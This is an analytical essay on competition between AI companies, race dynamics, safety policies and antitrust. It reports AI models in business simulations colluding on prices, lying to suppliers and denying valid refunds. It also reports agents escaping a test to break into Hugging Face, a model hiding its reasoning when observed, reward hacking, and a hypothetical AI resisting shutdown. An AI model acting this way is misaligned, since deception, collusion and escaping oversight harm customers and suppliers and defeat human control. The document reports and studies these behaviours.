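Some language models have fixed prices in simulations. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that urgently needed stock. The markup could be ordinary business, but directing competitors to expensive suppliers is a clear case of raising rivals' costs.

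Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a later Arena contest. According to Inc. Russia, Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, which cost them $1.50 each. It then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for its rival to be fined or disqualified.

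The agreement collapsed because each seller could earn more by undercutting the others. At $2.15, three sellers who share the market equally each make 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. A seller who charges $2.14 and takes every customer makes 64 cents a bottle on all the sales, almost three times as much in total. The sellers were in a prisoner's dilemma, but in this case it helped customers, who paid less when the cartel failed.

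Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena runs. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also reported. In one case it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It offered rivals wholesale discounts only if they charged the prices it specified, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also invented cheaper quotes to bargain with suppliers, and paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six runs, ignoring some valid claims.

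Not every model behaved like this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no collusion among these three newer models, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about what they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

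Bad conduct did not reliably earn the models more money. GPT-5.5, which Andon Labs' co-founder called "basically clean" in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, won its Arena round by charging less. Opus 4.8, however, was more honest than earlier Claude models and earned less. In the September contest, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, while Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 had about $8,000 each. All three had deceived suppliers, so deception alone can't explain GPT-6 Sol's lead.

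Rivalry also can't explain all of the misconduct. A seller with no competitors can still save money by lying to suppliers and refusing refunds. Only the cartels and the attempts to control other sellers required competitors. To find out whether rivalry increases deception, researchers would need to compare how often the same model deceives suppliers when it runs a machine alone and when it competes.

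These simulations also made misconduct unusually safe. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them, and the models knew they were in a simulation, according to Inc. Russia. Andon Labs acknowledged that its evidence was too anecdotal to rank models by trustworthiness. But its co-founder argued that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has yet shown that AI models do. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models start real businesses and compete for profit, could help to answer this question. In early results, one business selling same-day funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503.

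### Evidence about executives or about AI systems?

Only the first of these experiments observed people. It modestly supports the idea that one company's risky decision encourages its rival to take risks too. This fits the earlier market experiments, in which people who expected others to trade at a charity's expense traded more themselves. But online volunteers competing for £2 may behave very differently from executives.

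Language models are a poor substitute for executives. Under identical rules, one model chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time and another 83 percent, so at least one of them must be a very bad guide to how people respond to a race. If a sentence about the company's executive can move a model most of the way from one extreme to the other, its choices may reflect the prompt more than competition. Models are also trained on many accounts of price wars and ruthless businessmen, and may repeat those stories when asked to run a company.

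The training experiment is more useful for comparison with companies. Nobody asked the models to deceive customers, but if false claims win customers, training that keeps what wins will preserve those claims, regardless of what the trainer intends. A company that promotes its best salespeople without checking what they told customers runs the same risk. This follows from how selection works, and the experiment doesn't measure how often it happens in real companies.

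The results are much better evidence about the AI systems themselves, which will matter more as companies let AI agents set prices and deal with suppliers. An executive could tell an agent to maximise profit and never learn how it did so, as the senior managers Robert Jackall studied did with their subordinates, although an AI agent may leave a complete written record.

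## What AI companies and their leaders did in 2025 and 2026

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI companies limit their own conduct largely through voluntary policies. These policies list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases such a model. Between February 2025 and February 2026, three companies made their policies depend partly on what their competitors do.

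In April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it might adjust its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, paraphrased this as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." OpenAI's own version was more guarded, since it promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The replacement argument, that someone else would do the harm anyway, could justify such a clause, but only if the competitor's system would do most of that harm.

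In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the necessary protections, even if its competitors carried on. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). It now promises to consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to publish risk reports every three to six months and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

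Anthropic's reason was that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. Kaplan denied that the company had reversed course.

Anthropic had already departed from a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025, it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company also said its current policy set out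 which abilities would require the fourth level.

Google had made its promises conditional before either of them did. In February 2025 it wrote that its use of the safeguards in its policy might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, saying the safeguards would protect society only if every developer used them. The same month it dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

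Meta and xAI had made weaker safety commitments, so they had less to withdraw. In its first policy, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not reduce. But it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than those already available might not qualify. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft policy that month and promised a final one within three months. It missed the deadline, released Grok 4 in July, and published the final policy in August.

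Counting broken promises would make the companies that promised most look worst. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, instead graded what companies did about risk, safety and governance. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek an F, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index*.

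### Money and resignations

Goldman Sachs estimated that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, as Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. Frontier companies have to outpace their competitors to earn a return on that spending. Anthropic's investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, and it was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November.

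Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month it raised money at the $380 billion valuation, but did not claim that one caused the other. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the company's value was rising throughout this period. Anthropic has some protection from its shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance their interests against the public good, and an independent trust can elect most of its board. But according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, the few such companies on the stock market are much smaller, so nobody knows how well this arrangement will protect it.

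Some employees thought their companies were already compromising their values. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026. In a farewell post quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

The best-known resignation was Jacob Coxon's, in September. Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts drew more than 100 million views, and he left Anthropic before his stock options vested, according to Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Giving up that money is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, though not that he was right. Another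 Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had recently quit and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", Business Standard reported.

In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson's concerns were mostly about everyday harms and the company's culture. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week, but the dismissals alone don't show whether the company was punishing criticism or misconduct.

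Many employees who stayed had worries similar to those of the people who resigned in protest. In July, about 1,337 employees of AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders.

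### Rival leaders call for a slowdown

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a serious accident in which its AI agents got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic then reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

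In August OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed scaling up its models, partly because of early signs that its next model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. It used the time to strengthen safeguards, and later released the model. Rodriguez reported that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the slowdown, though a real sacrifice for the company, did not resolve their doubts.

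On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately slow down when safety measures cannot keep up. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to do much damage and researchers could learn little about the danger from them. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators at each company, then common standards for American companies, and finally international agreements.

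Within a day, the leaders of three rivals had backed him, but their positions differed. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and had earlier suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. Hassabis connected the essay to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

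None of them offered to stop alone, though Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, suggested that the companies saw themselves as facing a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. He also noted that AI stocks fell that week.

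Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not slowdowns they decided on case by case. In June, Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, but the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not believe the call was genuine, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's September essay. The release doesn't contradict the essay, in which Amodei did not ask companies to stop releasing models, but it shows how little a call for restraint commits anyone to.

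### Letting evaluators in

The calls did produce one concrete change. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, employee-like access to its premises and researchers. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

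The first big test of these arrangements was a report that METR published on November 5. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, four METR researchers estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

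This reason is plausible, but a company could give it for hiding almost anything. The publication of METR's finding does not prove that METR is independent. The finding alarmed people worried about safety, but a company about to sell shares might be happy for investors to learn that its research is accelerating. Publication of a finding that hurt Anthropic commercially would be a better test. METR also needs the company's permission to be there, whereas bank examiners have legal powers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both companies for letting evaluators in but thought that neither had granted the full access it promised.

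### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a statement that ended by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". At least 80 people signed at first, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 had signed within a week. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and entrepreneurs who want AI to advance faster.

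The statement makes three main accusations:

- **Racing towards a danger it warns about.** Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that AI capable of building its own successors "might increase the risks of humans losing control". Its share-offering documents told investors that each version of Claude directly speeds up development of the next. Amodei has said he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself, so the company distinguishes between AI that helps researchers and AI that replaces them.
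- **Weakening its safety pledges.** The February policy change is a matter of record, although Anthropic disputes that it made anyone less safe.
- **Lobbying for rules that suit it.** Here the record is mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, a California safety bill, and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs without formally supporting it. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law on transparency. The Center for AI Safety argues that it supports rules it already meets and resists those that would restrict it.

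Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Amodei came closest to replying the next day, when he said at the Nasdaq stock exchange that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. In October he had answered similar criticism by listing choices that had cost the company money. It had delayed a model called Mythos, aggressively filtered out biological questions, refused to sell to Chinese companies, and fallen out with the US defence department over restrictions on the department's use of Claude. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agreed that these choices were expensive but thought Anthropic had little alternative in several cases.

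Some signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Max Tegmark signed too, although the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had given Anthropic its highest grade in 2025. Both judgements can be right if the best company in the industry is still unsafe. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said that some other organisations agreed in private but did not sign because they feared damaging relationships or losing funding. Anthropic's leaders fund much of the research on AI safety.

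### A six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was too slow. He considered six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

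Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was postponing training by more than a month, as Tech Trenches pointed out in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't check how long the delay is. However, a false statement to investors would be illegal, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. We would expect a much shorter postponement than the delay itself when only one company slows down, because its rivals continue and so does Anthropic's own smaller-scale research. The estimate comes from a model of a process that nobody has observed, and it covers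 only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or easier to control, the delay could reduce the danger by more than the estimate suggests.

The delay did not obviously cost Anthropic's shareholders anything. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon, so we can't tell how investors felt about the delay, but they did not panic. A longer delay, or one that held back a product already earning money, would test investors more. Amodei has said that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of its several-month lead.

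### Treatment of rivals

Most of the aggressive conduct between AI companies could benefit the company responsible even if it did nothing to weaken a rival, so it is not clearly sabotage.

**Cutting off access.** In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power. In August Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access, Wired reported. Anthropic said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry. Turning away a paying customer looks like raising a rival's costs, unless the computing power was worth more elsewhere or the customer was copying the product. Anthropic cited scarce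 computing power for Windsurf and something close to copying for OpenAI, and outsiders can't easily verify either claim.

**Hiring.** Meta recruited researchers from several rivals in 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta's technology chief accused him of exaggerating. A researcher is useful to Meta even if OpenAI replaces her the next day, so this is ordinary competition. Hiring people mainly to keep them from working elsewhere would be sabotage.

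**Lawsuits.** In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's employees to get trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's first complaint because it described wrongdoing by the employees rather than by OpenAI, but let xAI file another. The dismissal does not show whether xAI was defending itself against a real theft or sabotaging a rival by suing over claims it didn't believe, as National Cash Register seems to have done with some of its patents.

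**Copying models.** In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. It is closer to free-riding than to sabotage because it improves the copier's own product, though it may break the copied company's terms of use and reduce that company's reward for research.

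**Lobbying.** In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competition. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Albergotti (2025) called this a convenient line for the company's opponents and judged its leaders sincere. A rule can still burden rivals when its supporters are sincere, but SB 53 was poorly suited to burdening small competitors. Amodei said it affected only companies with annual revenue above $500 million (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*).

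Anthropic's support for export controls is closer to sabotage in its effects. Limits on selling advanced chips to China raise Chinese developers' costs, while American developers can still buy the chips freely. Amodei says he supports the controls because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If he would support them even if Anthropic gained nothing, his support is not sabotage, although the controls would harm Chinese companies just as much.

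Lobbying can also involve pressure on people who are not competitors. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had made legal threats against supporters of SB 53. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI had sent him a subpoena demanding private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk, who was suing it, had funded its critics. Calvin has since also criticised Anthropic over its draft of a federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the draft.

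The clearest attempts to damage a rival's standing have been verbal. In November 2026 Altman said that a future in which people lose all control was "a terrible sales pitch", and Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against handing society over to AI. Amodei denied wanting either and accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans without changing their products, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Such criticism may be self-serving, but it can also help the public, as Progresso's advertisements about Campbell's soup did.

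This list covers only what became public. A company that hacked competitors or planted false stories about them would try to hide it, so the lack of proven cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

### When cooperation may be illegal

If each company is afraid to slow down alone, they could solve this by agreeing to slow down together, but US antitrust law might get in the way. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement to release better models later could count as one.

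On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company was then called. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk to each other about safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

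To win, the subscribers have to show that the companies agreed on something. Altman can legally read Amodei's essay and decide that OpenAI should slow down too, but it may be illegal for him to promise to slow down if Amodei does the same. Four leaders who publicly endorse an idea within a day of each other could have decided separately or made an agreement, and the differences between their proposals suggest that they had not settled on a plan. The subscribers' lawyers will want to ask about Altman's suggestion, reported by Umoh, that leading companies were discussing collective action.

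Concern for safety may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court held that this could not justify the ban. Regulators also have practical reasons to be suspicious when companies agree to hold back a technology, because the companies may be protecting themselves rather than the public, as BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen did when they colluded over diesel emissions.

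In *Pennington*, a case about coal wages, the Supreme Court held that competitors may lobby the government together, even if they hope the result will hurt a rival. AI companies can therefore cooperate more safely by jointly asking for a law that makes them all slow down. Such a law would also be easier to enforce than a private promise, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

The companies also face legal risk for developing AI. On November 12, four advocacy groups sued the same four companies and Meta for developing AI that the companies do not know how to control, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*.

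The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies should be exempt from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). The guidance could cover, for example, whether companies may share safety test results or discuss the dates of training runs. But it would not bind the courts, so customers could still sue.

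## How far the comparison between companies and AI races holds

People compare companies with AI in two ways, and either comparison could hold without the other. Some treat AI developers as ordinary firms under unusually strong competition, and predict their behavior from the record of coal mines, banks and car makers. Others say that a corporation is itself like a badly designed AI, because both can be powerful and hard to stop while pursuing a goal that only roughly matches what people want.

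### Predicting conduct from past disasters

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argued that competition would lead AI companies to cut corners, as it had led other companies to. By their account, Ford learned from crash tests that the fuel tank of its Pinto, introduced in 1970, would often explode, but decided that a fix costing $11 per car was too expensive. Before the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people, the plant's owner had cut spending on maintenance and training as its profits fell. They also cited Boeing's 737 MAX.

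They thought the same pattern had already begun in AI. When Microsoft launched a search engine with a chatbot in February 2023, its chief executive announced that a race was starting. Within weeks, the chatbot had threatened users. A Microsoft executive wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

Hendrycks and his colleagues also compared competition between companies to natural selection, which needs only variation, inheritance and different rates of spread. If careful companies grow more slowly than careless ones, the careless ones will come to dominate the industry, even if nobody in it wants that.

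Three disasters preceded by cost-cutting don't show how often cost-cutting leads to disaster. It is also unclear whether competition was to blame each time. A monopolist can also save $11 per car, and a company with falling profits may neglect maintenance whoever its competitors are. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats corporate indifference, in which a company accepts a known risk for profit, as a separate danger from a race. Boeing's hurry to match Airbus is a closer parallel to an AI race. The argument from natural selection is also weaker for frontier AI than for an industry of small garages or shoemakers, because there are only a handful of companies for selection to act on.

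### Why aviation is different

In 2020 Will Hunt studied aviation and found little sign of a race to the bottom on safety. Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new model, and they can face enormous claims after a crash. Airlines and passengers care about safety too, and crashes are widely reported. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (2025) also points to the industry's tight regulation, shared standards and certification of new technology.

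Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) asks why they do not race to the bottom on safety. It suggests that the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm their unsafe products cause.

Penalties for cutting corners can make safety the better choice for both companies in a prisoner's dilemma. If each company would gain 1 by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, an expected penalty of more than 1 outweighs that gain.

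Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought that each of these protections was weaker for AI:

- **Customers** cannot easily judge how dangerous a complex model is. Passengers can't inspect aviation software either, but a regulator does it for them.
- **Regulators** may not be able to measure the danger, and even the developers may underestimate it. AI companies can also move to another country fairly easily.
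- **Courts** may struggle to hold one company responsible for harm that is spread across society, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

They added that if a single system put its developer years ahead of everyone else, customers and courts would probably react too late to matter.

American AI companies' closest equivalent to aviation's common rules is a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, according to Gan, whose model suggests that it would not slow the race. In that model, if every company had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would also raise the share used to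 make AI more capable from 50 to 75 percent, which would cancel part of the benefit.

Aviation's protections also have limits. Boeing had a regulator, customers who cared about crashes and a great deal to lose in court, and 346 people still died, partly because the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Aviation has also stayed safe by adopting AI slowly, and in 2025 Europe and the United States still kept it out of safety-critical aircraft systems. An AI company can't leave AI out, because AI is the product it sells. Many of aviation's rules exist because investigators learned from earlier crashes, but nobody could learn from an AI disaster that killed everyone.

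### The danger of calling it a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warns that talk of an AI race could do harm by itself, as could a real race. The risks include corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of international conflict. The paper suggests looking for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

A stag hunt shows how talk of an AI race could cause one. With a prize of 10 and an even chance of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 20, a developer should hold back only if it sees more than a one-third chance that its rival will too. If talk of a race lowers its estimate of that chance from 40 to 20 percent, it will race. For similar reasons, Askell and colleagues listed trust among the factors that help developers cooperate, and proposed correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development.

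Most of the argument since then has been about China. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, the California safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI." The legal paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this use of national security to argue against rules "Regulation Sacrifice."

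People can benefit from a story that is true, so these motives do not settle whether China is racing. Transformer noted that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI, and a secret government programme would not appear in a published plan.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in *Against racing to AGI* that they did not think a race to AGI was under way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) added that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on exporting advanced chips. They thought China might feel forced to race if the belief that a race is under way became widespread.

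A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the existing AI race as one between mostly American companies. If that is right, AI is more like aviation than it seems, because one government could bind most competitors with the same rule. But if Chinese companies are close behind, an American rule would leave some serious rivals free to keep racing, and governments would need an agreement they could verify.

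### The corporation as a misaligned AI

In 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared companies to a ruthless AI. Elon Musk had imagined a strawberry-picking AI that improves itself until it destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) replied that we have already built machines with no remorse or insight, and "we just call them corporations" (quoted in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech*). He thought technology executives feared a ruthless AI because they were ruthless themselves, and had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017).

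An economist dismissed the essay as "an incoherent mess" in Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017). The blogger Scott Alexander gave a more useful answer in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that stars resemble fusion power plants, but that doesn't mean nobody will build one. Likewise, corporations might resemble a dangerous AI without making a real one any less likely. If anything, the fact that we struggle to control corporations is a reason to worry more about AI.

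Alexander had written about a related problem in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He argued that competition can force people to give up everything they value that doesn't help them win, even if they would all prefer to keep it. He named this Moloch, after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In this account, competition is the system with the wrong goal, and corporations are caught in it like everyone else.

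A monopolist should behave as badly as a company with many rivals if Chiang is right that the corporation is the problem, but should have room to behave better if Alexander is right that the problem is competition. National Cash Register fits Chiang's account, because it attacked small competitors when it already had most of the market. The New York garages fit Alexander's, because they passed more dirty cars when they had more competitors.

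### Contracts that leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, made the comparison more precise. A company pays an employee according to a contract, and a developer trains many AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Neither the contract nor the reward function can cover every situation. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by going in circles without finishing the race.

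Contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. The people who write them cannot think of everything, and covering every case would take too much work. Courts also cannot verify some important things, just as developers do not know how to train some goals into an AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that mistakes in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should plan for them.

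Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrated the difference between people and machines with a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A person whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it, because she knows that she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. They thought that a reliable AI would also need some way to consult the laws and social norms that fill in what a contract leaves out.

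Corporations also get their norms through people. When Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, the company had reason to care because its employees, customers and advertisers did. But norms and laws work only when somebody enforces them. Massey Energy's bonus formula gave no weight to safety violations, and neither the law nor Don Blankenship's conscience made up for this omission in time.

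Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also pointed out a difference that favours AI. Employees have their own interests, but a developer chooses what to reward an AI for, so the developer and the AI can in principle share a goal. In practice, when the reward function differs from what the developer wants, either may do well at the other's expense.

### A company is made of people

The main objection to Chiang's comparison is that a corporation can act only through people, who can refuse, leak documents or resign. Askell and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this, because people who care about others run companies, invest in them and work for them. They also warned that treating companies as pure profit-seekers could help make them so.

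Employees have had mixed success. Regional managers at Wells Fargo and a supervisor at Boeing warned their superiors and were ignored. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew enormous attention, but other people could continue his work. Employees probably have the most power when they are hard to replace and many of them object at once.

Corporations are also slow and divided. Their managers disagree, compete for promotion and wait for approval, and Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned that a company has no single set of aims. A superintelligent AI might have none of these weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues argued that it could spread copies of itself across the internet or talk people out of switching it off, and that expecting to control it would be like expecting small children to control an adult. If so, judging such an AI by our experience with corporations would probably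 lead us to underestimate the danger.

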